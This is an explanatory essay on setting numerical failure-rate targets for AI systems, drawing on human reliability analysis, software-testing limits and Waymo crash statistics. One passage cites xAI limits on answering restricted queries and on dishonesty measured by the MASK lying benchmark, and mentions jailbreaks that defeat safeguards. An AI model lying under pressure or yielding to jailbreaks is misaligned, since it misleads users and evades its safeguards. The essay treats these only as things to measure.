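*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) lists several developers' numerical thresholds. The developer Magic set its cyber threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of an attack, and Meta referred to vulnerabilities that expert teams would need a month or more to find. xAI defined catastrophic misuse as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also set a severity level for catastrophic risk, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. These figures describe an ability or the size of a harm, but not how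 often the harm would be permitted.

A complete limit would have the form that *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends, "less than X% chance of $Y million in economic damage per year". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 0% on this criterion because it describes severe harm in deaths and dollars but attaches no probabilities to specific risks. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts risk estimates as ranges of probability and damage, but also accepts labels such as "moderate". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) still described thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

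The AI developer xAI has published permitted failure rates. Its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) required the model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries and to have a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* dismisses both limits as near-meaningless and objects that xAI did not specify whether the limit on restricted queries applied to jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards.

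The one-in-20 limit omits the formula's N and h, so it does not establish how much harm it permits. If users send 10,000 restricted queries a day, a model exactly at the limit answers 15,000 a month. Keeping serious harms to one a month would then require h to be no higher than one in 15,000. xAI might have grounds to believe h is that low for some restricted subjects. These criteria date from August 2025, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June 2026, is the document to consult for its current policy.

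### False precision

One objection is that 3.3 × 10^-8 looks like a measurement but is the quotient of three rough guesses. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and mislead people who compare unlike risks. For cybercrime, for example, Anterola and colleagues start from annual global damage of about $500 billion, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. Much of this thirtyfold difference arises because the two figures measure different things.

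The objection to exact digits is right, and a developer should publish the target as a range. Even a wide range can settle some decisions. A model that gives the dangerous advice in 1% of conversations about emergency symptoms misses the target at every value of h in the table above, where the loosest limit is 0.33%. A model that passes 90,000 representative trials without a failure meets the target at every value. The decision depends on h only when the result falls between these two, and then the developer knows that following up users after failures is worth the money.

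A capability threshold also depends on guesses, because deciding that a certain ability calls for stronger safeguards means assuming something about how many people would misuse it and how often they would succeed. If those assumptions are written down as separate values for T, N and h, critics can challenge each one. It also becomes harder for a company to reach a convenient answer, especially if different outside assessors estimate the different steps, as Koessler and colleagues suggest.

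This reply is weaker for catastrophes. With no past cases, estimates of h can span so many powers of ten that no feasible test settles the decision. Anterola and colleagues describe their cyber parameters as illustrative and give no number for biological risk because the evidence is too thin. In such cases the calculation is mainly useful for finding which missing fact matters most.

### Current agents against such targets

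Targets are much looser for systems with less traffic. Suppose an AI agent handles 10,000 refund requests a month for an airline, one failure in a hundred costs a customer a lot of money, and the airline tolerates one such case a month. The target failure rate is then 1%. If an employee checks each decision and catches nine failures in ten, h falls tenfold and the target rises to 10%. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks would therefore be acceptable only with the check, since without it the agent would fail ten times too often. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* uses the same 90% figure to argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy.

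For that study, researchers at Princeton tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest of which were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of web research and file handling, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, after dropping 24 others because of errors in the benchmark. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and asked each model how confident it was in its result.

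Outcome consistency, one of the twelve measures calculated, is the average over tasks of (2q − 1)², where q is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five attempts succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. A high score therefore means that the agent succeeds and fails at the same tasks each time, even if it is usually wrong.

Outcome consistency was low across the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Most handled broken tools and changed formats well, but several did noticeably worse when the researchers only reworded the task. Newer models estimated their overall success rate more accurately, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which tasks they had failed. On τ-bench, the newest models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation.

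The combined reliability score excludes safety because an average could hide a rare disaster. Safety is calculated from the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity, which resembles p × h without the volume.

Neither benchmark is large enough to support even the 1% target for the airline. The 26 τ-bench tasks provide only about 26 independent trials, because five attempts at the same task are not independent of each other. A perfect record on them would give an upper bound of about 11% on the failure rate, and a perfect record on GAIA's 165 tasks would give a bound of 1.8%.

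The researchers also doubt that a classical failure rate can yet be applied to agents in general. Such a rate requires an agreed definition of failure, a known operational profile and stable operating conditions, and an agent that browses the open web has none of these. They propose measuring behaviour now and developing the formal definitions in parallel. An airline doesn't need to wait for a general definition, because it can specify what counts as a wrong refund, take the mix of requests from its own records and control which tools the agent uses.

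## The case for human error rates as the standard

The human standard accepts an AI system when it fails no more often than the people who now do the work, whereas a numerical target is based on how much harm people will tolerate. If a hospital's doctors misread one scan in fifty and an AI system misreads one in a hundred, a hospital that waits for a system that misreads one in a million keeps the doctors' higher error rate in the meantime.

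Human error rates are also high enough to test against. In *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, a manual for analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011) expect the probability of an operator error after an accident has begun to be between one in ten and one in 10,000. By the zero-failure bound, showing that a machine does better takes 30 to 30,000 trials without a failure. Whaley and colleagues suggest never estimating the probability of a single error at below one in 100,000. Men in their forties die of heart attacks at a rate of about one per million hours, so an estimate of one in a million would have to include the chance that the operator collapses at the controls.

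Using the human error rate as a standard requires knowing it, and employers seldom measure it. The figures people usually quote are shares of accidents. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that human failure accounts for 50% to 90% of accidents, depending on the industry. These shares don't give an error rate, because they don't include how many times people did the same work correctly.

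### Estimating human error

A *human error probability* is the number of errors in a defined task divided by the number of opportunities for error. When those counts are not available, engineers estimate it through *human reliability analysis*, which they developed largely to assign probabilities to operator actions in the event trees of nuclear plants.

The oldest widely used method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook. The analyst breaks a task into steps as small as reading a gauge or turning a switch, gives each step a nominal error probability, adjusts it for conditions such as stress, and combines the steps in an event tree. For example, if a hypothetical task has three steps with error probabilities of 0.003, 0.001 and 0.001, and any uncorrected error makes the task fail, the probability of failure is about 0.005.

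HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, is quicker because it starts from a type of task. A routine, highly practised task has a nominal error probability of 0.02. For each adverse condition, the analyst takes the method's maximum multiplier and judges what proportion of the effect applies. The maximum for shortage of time is 11, so if 40% of the effect applies, the factor is (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1, or 5, and the error probability rises to 0.1.

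SPAR-H uses only two nominal error probabilities, 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. Diagnosis covers all the thinking from interpreting instruments to deciding to act, and action covers steps such as pressing a button. The analyst then rates eight factors, including available time, stress, training and the quality of procedures, and multiplies the nominal probability by a number for each. Under ordinary conditions every multiplier is 1, so a task that requires both diagnosis and action has an estimated error probability of about 1.1%.

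Suppose an operator with little training has barely enough time to diagnose an unfamiliar fault while a loud alarm sounds continuously. Once diagnosed, the fault takes a few seconds to correct, so the operator has enough time for the action.

| Part | Nominal value | Time | Stress | Training | Combined factor | Error probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.01 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 200 | 0.67 |
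| Action | 0.001 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.006 |

Simple multiplication would give 0.01 × 200 = 2 for diagnosis, which is impossible for a probability. SPAR-H therefore has a correction, in which N is the nominal value and F the combined factor:

NF / (N(F − 1) + 1) = 2 / 2.99 ≈ 0.67

The formula is the same as multiplying the odds. A nominal error probability of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 200 gives odds of 200 to 99, which is a probability of 200/299, or about 0.67. Since the operator can fail at either part, the total probability of failure is 0.67 + 0.006 − (0.67 × 0.006), still about 0.67.

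Whaley and colleagues apply the correction only when the product exceeds one, so a combined factor of 100 gives a failure probability of exactly 1, while the worse factor of 200 gives 0.67. Applying the correction throughout would avoid this. They also warn analysts against counting one influence twice, so the stress factor in this example is legitimate only because the noise is a separate problem from the shortage of time.

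### Predictions against real crews

The main check on these methods took place in a full simulator of a nuclear control room at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Teams of analysts predicted how operating crews would perform in simulated accidents, and researchers compared the predictions with what real crews did. The second phase covered nine actions after the rupture of a steam generator tube, according to the NRC, and the third covered four after a loss of feedwater.

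The predictions agreed poorly with the experimental results. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* reports that they were too low in one accident scenario and too high in another, with a scatter of "close to three digits", which apparently means nearly a factor of a thousand. The predictions depended heavily on the analyst's knowledge and experience because the methods left so much to interpretation.

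Simulator tests can't establish the smaller probabilities either. If fourteen crews all perform an action correctly, the upper bound on their error rate is still 19%. A developer who claims that a model beats a calculated human error probability of 0.001 may therefore be comparing the model's measured error rate with a guess.

Newer methods make more use of data. The NRC's IDHEAS-ECA divides an action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. For each, the analyst selects the ways it could fail and the conditions that make failure more likely, and software calculates the result. The method draws on IDHEAS-DATA, a collection of 27 tables of error data. *KRAIL* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reproduces some entries. Railway operators starting a shift failed to check hardware 20% of the time unless their instructions specified it. People assessing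 an emergency wrongly dismissed critical data with a probability of 0.0016 if they had no prior expectation, and 0.25 if they had formed a mistaken one.

The second pair of numbers comes from expert judgment, as do several others in the sample, so the tables still have the old weakness. But they show how much a single "human error rate" leaves out, since the same person doing the same task is about 150 times more likely to err after forming the wrong idea.

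### A worker and a checker

Organisations rarely rely on one person for important work. If a worker errs once in a hundred times and a checker misses one error in a hundred, the pair would let through one in 10,000, provided that the checker's mistakes have nothing to do with the worker's. THERP has formulas for cases in which they do. If k is the probability that the checker would fail independently, the probability of failing after the worker has failed is

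a + (1 − a)k

where a is the degree of dependence. THERP has five levels of a:

| Dependence | a | Checker misses the error (k = 0.01) | Worker errs and checker misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.01 | 1.0 × 10^-4 |
| Low | 1/20 | 0.060 | 6.0 × 10^-4 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 0.151 | 1.5 × 10^-3 |
| High | 1/2 | 0.505 | 5.1 × 10^-3 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1.0 × 10^-2 |

At moderate dependence, the pair fails fifteen times as often as a calculation that assumes independence predicts. The checker's own skill hardly matters at that level, because even an otherwise perfect checker (k = 0) would miss one error in seven.

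Swain and Guttmann gave no documented basis for the values of *a* and recommended revising them when data became available. Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that engineers have used the values unchanged for more than forty years. Yang and Park estimated *a* from the errors of student operators starting up a simulated reactor. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%, and most were well above THERP's moderate level of 14%.

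These estimates are shaky. Each pair had 12 to 16 attempts and only one or two in which both actions failed. Yang and Park also assumed an independent error probability of 0.001, although the students failed some of the preceding actions in up to a third of attempts. With an independent probability of 10%, the lowest estimate would fall from 20% to 11%. And the study concerns one person performing successive actions, which is not quite the same as one person checking another. (Professional operators made too few errors on this simulator for the analysis, which is encouraging for nuclear power and inconvenient for research.)

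### People checking AI

When an employee reviews an AI system's output, people usually hope for the result in the first row of the table, which is one uncaught error in 10,000 outputs.

Review conditions often make independence unlikely. Whaley and colleagues expect dependence when a checker knows and trusts the operator and works without a form. They attribute dependence between larger actions to a misunderstanding of the situation that persists from one action to the next. Reviewers can easily adopt such a misunderstanding from an AI system's fluent summary if they read it before looking at the evidence. They are more likely to stay independent if they reach a conclusion before seeing the AI's answer.

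Reviewers' attention may also lapse, since people's performance typically drops after about 30 minutes of continuous monitoring, according to Whaley and colleagues. As an AI system's error rate falls, reviewers encounter errors less often and may find it harder to stay alert, so k may rise.

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, is more optimistic about using AI to check people. He objects to a laboratory-safety benchmark that judged models unsafe because they identified fewer than 70% of hazards. He calculates that if a researcher notices 80% of hazards and an AI assistant notices 70%, together they miss 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, of hazards. He argues that an AI system doesn't get tired or grow used to danger, so its errors should be largely unrelated to human lapses.

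The calculation assumes independence, but Radpour offers no measurement of it. The joint miss rate would be 8% with THERP's moderate dependence, 13% with high dependence, and 20% with complete dependence, the same as for the researcher alone. Both would miss hazards that are hard for everyone to spot, such as those from a chemical that the written protocol omits.

Radpour acknowledges that people may also defer to the machine. If the researcher relaxes and finds only 60% of hazards, the pair misses 12% even when their errors are otherwise independent. His case allows for considerable deference, because the pair would still do better than the researcher working alone unless the researcher's own detection rate fell to a third or less. But it also requires the researcher to act on the AI's warnings, and false alarms give people a reason to ignore them.

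He cites clinical research in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. This supports the claim that a doctor with an AI system can do better than a doctor without one, but it does not establish that the AI system's errors are independent of the doctor's. If the AI system acted purely as a check, it failed to prevent 55% of the doctors' errors. Determining whether that is more than independence would predict requires the AI system's error rate when working alone.

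### When equal rates are not equal

Equal error rates can affect people very differently. Suppose a hundred bank employees and an AI system each wrongly reject 1% of loan applications. The employees' mistakes are scattered, so someone who is wrongly turned down has a good chance with a different employee. The AI system may reject everyone with a certain kind of income, and those applicants would get the same answer from another copy of the system at another branch.

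Supporters of the human standard can reply that people share mistakes too, especially if they had the same training, and that a developer who finds a repeated error can correct it in every copy at once. Correcting a hundred employees takes longer and doesn't always last. But the developer's correction works only if someone finds the error. A bank that looks only at its overall rejection rate would not find it, so it also needs error rates for separate groups of applicants.

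An AI system with a lower error rate than humans can still make more errors if it does more work. If lawyers review 10,000 contracts a year and make serious errors in 2%, 200 of the reviews are bad. An AI system with half their error rate may be so cheap that the firm reviews 100,000 contracts, and 1,000 of those reviews are bad. Whether this is worse depends on what would have happened to the other 90,000 contracts without the system. If nobody would have read them, even a fallible review probably helps. If cheap reviews encourage clients to sign contracts they would otherwise have avoided, the additional errors are harmful.

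Comparisons can also overlook that people correct some of their own errors. Xiao and colleagues describe recovery as detecting, indicating and correcting an error, and workplaces encourage it with self-checks and peer checks. A pharmacist who picks the wrong medicine once in a hundred times but notices nine times in ten hands over the wrong one once in a thousand times. An AI system that chooses wrongly once in 200 times and never notices makes half as many wrong choices but hands over the wrong medicine five times as often. Counting errors at the end of the process for both avoids this problem and also gives the AI system credit for any errors it corrects. People do not always recover, though. Whaley and colleagues note that the operators at Three Mile Island had many hours and still made mistakes.

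The public may demand a lower error rate from machines than from people. A patient may forgive a tired doctor, or at least know whom to blame, but feel differently about a company that knowingly sold a system with the same error rate. One response is that a stricter standard can also harm patients. If doctors make 1,000 serious errors a year and an AI system would make 500, waiting until the system makes only 100 means 500 avoidable errors for every year of delay. This argument is strong if the comparison is sound and the system's errors would occur instead of the doctors', but weaker if the figures come from an examination that resembles neither the doctors' work nor the system's.

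### A fair comparison

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) shows how much the conditions can matter in medical diagnosis. The study turned 304 difficult published cases into exercises in which the diagnostician has to ask questions and order tests. Twenty-one experienced physicians were right in about 20% of the cases they attempted, and an AI system built on OpenAI's o3 model was right in about 80%. The system's error rate of about 20% would fail almost any numerical target for medicine, but the physicians' error rate was about 80%.

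The physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or AI tools, all of which they might use in a hospital. The cases were unusual ones that a medical journal had chosen to publish, and a generalist would normally refer many such patients to a specialist. The result is good evidence about unaided diagnosis of hard cases, but it is little evidence of who makes more mistakes in an ordinary clinic, where much of the skill lies in recognising that a patient has nothing serious.

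A fairer study would draw its cases at random from the work that the AI system is meant to take over, and give the professionals their usual time, tools and help. Experts would judge each answer without knowing whether a person or a machine produced it. They would count only the errors that remained after the normal checks, and record how serious each one was. Distinguishing an error rate of 1% from one of 0.5% takes about 4,700 cases on each side, if the test is to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That would take a lot of professionals' time, but far less than demonstrating a rate of one in a million.

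If both sides work on the same cases, the researchers can also see whether the two sides make the same mistakes. Suppose each is wrong in 100 of 10,000 cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about one case. With THERP's moderate dependence, both would be wrong in about fifteen. To find out how much the reviewers defer to the AI, the study needs a third group of professionals, who see the AI's answer before giving their own.

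## The case that testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates

A fair comparison with human professionals takes a few thousand cases. By the zero-failure bound, demonstrating that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single machine running continuously. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that no statistical method available for software avoids the need for this much testing. Both worked at NASA's Langley Research Center, and their targets were the ones that aircraft makers had to meet.

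### Testing time

Butler and Finelli's example is stricter than the aviation limit: it allows a control system a failure probability of 10^-9 in a ten-hour flight, or about 10^-10 per hour. At that rate, a tester with one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. Ten thousand copies would reduce the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought that budgets rarely allowed for more than ten. One failure is also too little evidence to reliably distinguish a system that meets the requirement from one that fails ten times as often. To keep the chance of error small in both directions, they would wait for three failures, which would take 342 years on average even with 10,000 copies.

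Faster testing helps if the software seldom receives an input. Let R be the time needed to test one input, K the number of inputs per hour in real use, t the length of the mission in hours and P the permitted probability of failure. The mission has Kt inputs, so the permitted failure rate per input is about P/(Kt), and the average wait for a failure is

R × Kt / P

Flight-control software receives about ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in ten hours, so to meet the target it must fail on no more than about 2.8 × 10^-15 of them. At a tenth of a second per test, testing would again take 1.14 million years. It would take 1.3 years for software that receives one input a day, and 16 days for software that receives one a month. Butler and Finelli excluded such slow systems because they don't control anything in real time. They also warned that slow systems usually do more work per input, and that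 checking an answer may take longer than producing it.

### Several versions of the same program

The software equivalent of redundant hardware is to have separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote. Suppose three versions each fail on one input in a million. If they fail independently, two of them fail on the same input with a probability of about

3 × (10^-6)² = 3 × 10^-12

At one input per second, that is about 10^-8 failures per hour. Each version needs only 3 million trials without a failure to support its own failure rate.

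The difficulty is the same as with the two flight-control channels. The system fails whenever two of the three versions fail together, so the rate of joint failures in any pair can't exceed the system's failure rate. To show that the system fails less than once in a billion hours, a tester has to show that each pair fails together less often than that, and measuring this directly takes as long as testing the whole system. A shorter test can mislead, as in Butler and Finelli's example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. A tester who then assumed the versions failed independently would calculate a system failure rate about 300 times too low.

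Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in a 1986 experiment. They ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average. Joint failures were much more common than they would be if the versions failed independently, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Butler and Finelli report that other researchers confirmed this result.

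Littlewood gives two reasons. Programmers tend to make similar mistakes, and some inputs are harder than others for everyone. The effect of difficulty has a simple formula. Let θ be the probability that a newly written version fails on a particular input. Two versions that separate teams write without any contact both fail on that input with probability θ², and the average over all inputs is

mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

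Assuming independence gives only the first term. Suppose, with invented numbers, that versions fail only on the hardest 1% of inputs, and that each fails on 7% of those. The average failure rate is then 0.07%, as in the experiment. Under independence, two versions would fail together on about one input in 2 million, but the true rate is about one in 20,000, a hundred times higher. Language models from different companies may well have the same problem, since they all face the same ambiguous questions.

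According to Littlewood, the experiments agree that several versions voting together are still more reliable than one, but nobody can tell how much more without measuring it in each case. The experiments produce usable data only if joint failures are common enough to observe, so they can show that versions of a mediocre program don't fail independently, but they can never confirm that versions of an excellent one do.

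### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini published their argument in the same year. They asked what an observer who knows almost nothing else about a system can predict from a record without failures.

Let λ be the failure rate per hour, and suppose that the observer starts by treating every value of λ as equally plausible. At a given λ, the chance of t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). By Bayes' theorem, the observer's probability density for λ after the test is proportional to this expression, and scaling it so that the total probability is one gives

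t e^(−λt)

The chance of surviving another s hours is e^(−λs). Averaging it over that density gives

∫ t e^(−λt) e^(−λs) dλ = t / (t + s)

where the integral runs over all positive λ. If s equals t, the answer is one half. A system that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of getting through the next year. For a 99% chance of surviving a given period, the observer needs a clean record 99 times as long.

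The fleet in the aviation example flies 90 million hours over its lifetime. A failure condition exactly at the limit of 10^-9 per hour has a 91% chance of never occurring in that time. An observer with no evidence except failure-free operation would need about 960 million hours of it to justify the same 91% probability.

The answer depends somewhat on which prior is used to represent knowing "almost nothing" beforehand. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to low failure rates and raises the chance of surviving as long again from 50% to 71%. Even so, a practical test still couldn't demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

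### Proof, process and past products

If testing can't justify confidence in a very low failure rate, that confidence has to come from something known before the test. Littlewood examines the usual sources of such knowledge and finds them, if anything, weaker than testing.

He writes that careful development is necessary but that there is no evidence it is sufficient. Few people have recorded how reliable the software from a given development process was in use. Even a good record of past products shows only what to expect on average, and the next product may be worse. If fifty earlier products from the same team all met a target, the zero-failure bound on the share of the team's products that miss it would still be about 6%. If the target were 10^-9 failures per hour, confirming that all fifty met it would take billions of hours of use for each.

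A mathematical proof that a program satisfies its specification would rule out a whole class of failures. But people and proof software make errors, and a wrong proof gives no information about how often the program fails. Proof methods also work only on programs of limited size, and the specification may leave out something the engineers wanted.

Experts combined such evidence when they assessed the reactor protection software at Sizewell B. The original requirement was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. The assessors had evidence from the development process, from intensive tests that did not follow the operational profile, and from automated analysis of the code, except for parts that were too complex. They agreed that this evidence supported only one failure in 1,000 demands, which was enough once engineers had re-examined the plant's overall safety case. A statistical test of about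 46,000 demands, enough to demonstrate one failure in 10,000 at 99% confidence, took place after licensing.

Littlewood sees more promise in backing up a complex system with one simple enough to prove correct. Assume pessimistically that if the backup has any fault at all, it fails whenever the main system does. If the main system's failures are independent of whether the backup has a fault, then

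P(both fail) = P(main system fails) × P(backup has a fault)

If a main system fails once in 10,000 demands and its backup has an independent 1% chance of containing a fault, the calculated rate of joint failure is one in a million demands. This independence assumption is more plausible than the assumption that different versions fail independently, because it concerns whether a fault exists, not when a fault causes a failure. A hospital could apply the same arrangement to an AI system that orders medicines by adding a small program that refuses any dose above a fixed maximum. The calculation would then apply only to overdoses above that maximum.

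Littlewood's limits apply to what anyone can demonstrate about a system before it enters service. He does not deny that very reliable software exists. Civil aircraft have been as reliable in service as their engineers claimed beforehand, but equally competent engineers built an Ariane 5 rocket that was lost.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors seldom have the complete prior that Bayes' theorem requires. If they make up the missing details, those details can determine the answer, because a test with few or no failures does little to correct them. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, assessors specify only the part of the prior that they can justify. They then use the prior that gives the least confidence in the system among all those consistent with that part.

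Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied the method to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the rate to beat is p = 1.09 × 10^-8 per mile. The manufacturer aims to make the car a hundred times safer, at ε = 1.09 × 10^-10 per mile. Based on simulations and checks on the car's simpler backup systems, the assessor has confidence θ that the car meets this goal, and no opinion about how high its death rate is if it doesn't.

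If the test produces no deaths, the least favourable prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above p. A car in the second group is worse than a human driver, but by so little that a clean record is as likely as it can be. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers is

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

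n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

With θ at 90%, the logarithm is ln 2.11, or 0.747, and n is 69 million miles. The classical calculation requires 275 million.

| Confidence before the test that the car meets its goal | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it matches human drivers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The last row shows how much the result depends on the prior. An assessor who starts with 95% confidence doesn't need the test, but starting with 90% or 95% confidence is hard to justify when the goal is a hundred times better than human driving.

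The saving also disappears after a single death. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can have a rate below 10^-15 deaths per mile, since tyres and engines sometimes fail. Under their theorem, one death would raise the requirement at 90% prior confidence from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with 435 million for the classical method. This is because, under the least favourable prior after a death, the good cars are so safe that a death in one of them would be extremely unlikely, which makes the death strong evidence for the bad group. No amount of driving can support a claim stricter than the goal ε either, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates.

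### Where testing is enough

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replies that much safety-related software is small enough to test. He and his colleagues at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory built an automated test environment for a control algorithm already in service. It ran 320 tests a second on each processor core of ordinary hardware. With 32 cores, the 4.61 million trials needed to show a failure rate below one in a million with 99% confidence would take under eight minutes. Software that takes three 8-bit numbers and three on-off flags as input has about 134 million possible inputs, and the same machine could test them all in about four hours.

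Ashmore wants these numbers because the usual alternative distorts decisions. Engineers sometimes enter an absurdly low failure rate for software in a fault tree, such as 10^-31. In his example, an accident happens if a program and a mechanical part both fail, or if a third part fails alone. The mechanical part has a failure rate of 10^-2 and the third part has a rate of 10^-5. If the program is given a rate of 10^-31, only the third part seems worth improving. But if the program's rate is really 10^-2, the program and the mechanical part fail together at a rate of 10^-4, ten times the rate of the third part. An estimate right to within a factor of ten would be enough to show where to spend the money.

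He concedes that the method won't suit every program. For software that runs continuously, the 4.61 million trials become 4.61 million hours, which he regards as barely plausible. His speeds also depended on a program that could check each result against a formal specification, and the checking took most of the time. Without it, each core ran about a million cases a second, about 3,000 times as many as with it.

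### Self-driving cars

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate was below that of human drivers. *Certified Control* (2021) noted that the 20 million miles claimed by the robotaxi company Waymo fell far short of that.

Waymo now reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo (2026) had put the total at just over 220 million at the end of March, so at that pace the fleet passed 275 million in July. Its comparison with human drivers in the same areas counts crashes regardless of fault:

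| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo crashes, approximate | Expected for human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | −95% |

These numbers are large enough to support a claim about injuries. With three serious crashes, the upper confidence bound on the expected number is 7.75, so if the human benchmark is right, the reduction is at least 87%. The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected.

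The benchmark is the weaker part of the comparison. Waymo adjusts it for the districts where its cars drive and for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police, but not for the time of day. The comparison leaves out freeways, none of the five areas gets much snow, and Quartz (2026) adds that the cars travel only on roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo also did the analysis itself, although it uses crash reports filed with the federal regulator and publishes the data. Even so, the benchmark would have to overstate the human injury-crash rate more than fivefold to erase the difference.

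The mileage is still too small to draw conclusions about deaths. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths over this distance. Waymo says that it cannot yet show a statistically significant difference and does not report deaths separately. The 275-million-mile requirement applies only to a fleet with no deaths. It rises to 435 million miles with one death and 578 million with two. A fleet whose true death rate was 80% lower than human drivers' would still have a 45% chance of at least one death in 271 million miles. The national rate also covers motorways and country roads, so it is a poor baseline for cars that mostly drive in cities.

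Even this record is far from the levels Butler and Finelli discussed. At an assumed average of 25 miles an hour, 271 million miles is about 11 million hours. With no catastrophic failures, that would support a rate of about 3 × 10^-7 per hour, nearly 300 times the aviation limit. The evidence also comes from cars that were already carrying passengers. Waymo decides whether a new release is safe enough to deploy by other means, chiefly a structured argument it calls a safety case, and then uses the crash data to check that process.

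### What differs for language models

A language model that answers short questions is more like Butler and Finelli's exception than like a flight-control computer. Its reliability target applies to each response, and a developer can run thousands of copies at once. If a thousand copies each take five seconds per answer, they can complete 3 million trials in about four hours.

Cost then matters more than time. Suppose a short answer costs $0.002 to generate, and grading it costs another $0.002 if a different model does it or $1 if a person does. Suppose also that a two-hour agent task costs $5 to run, and grading it costs another $0.50 for a model or $20 for a person.

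| Trial and grader | Below 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer, model grades | $12 | $12,000 | $12 million |
| Short answer, person grades | $3,000 | $3 million | $3 billion |
| Agent task, model grades | $16,500 | $16.5 million | $16.5 billion |
| Agent task, person grades | $75,000 | $75 million | $75 billion |

Supporting the emergency-advice target of one failure in 30 million responses would cost $360,000 with a model as grader, which a large developer could easily afford. For short answers, the argument from testing time is therefore now much weaker for failure rates down to about one in a million, and perhaps lower. It still holds for agents. These costs also depend on the developer having a good enough grader and millions of independent, realistic queries, and either may be harder to obtain than the money for computing.

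Records from real use can add trials at little extra cost, but only if they contain enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a car's safety monitor, which can fail by braking needlessly or by not braking when it should. If the log counts failures without separating the two kinds, even an assessor who tries to be cautious may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. A developer who records only that a content filter made four mistakes has the same problem, because blocking a harmless question is much less serious than letting a dangerous answer through.

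### Evidence from earlier versions

All of this evidence applies to only one version of a system. Littlewood points out that there is no upper limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and that the conservative course is to treat a program as new, with no record, after any fix. Waymo, by contrast, pools the miles from all its software releases, because dividing them would leave too few for each. Its 271 million miles therefore come from a series of software versions, with more from the recent ones, and no single version has driven that many miles.

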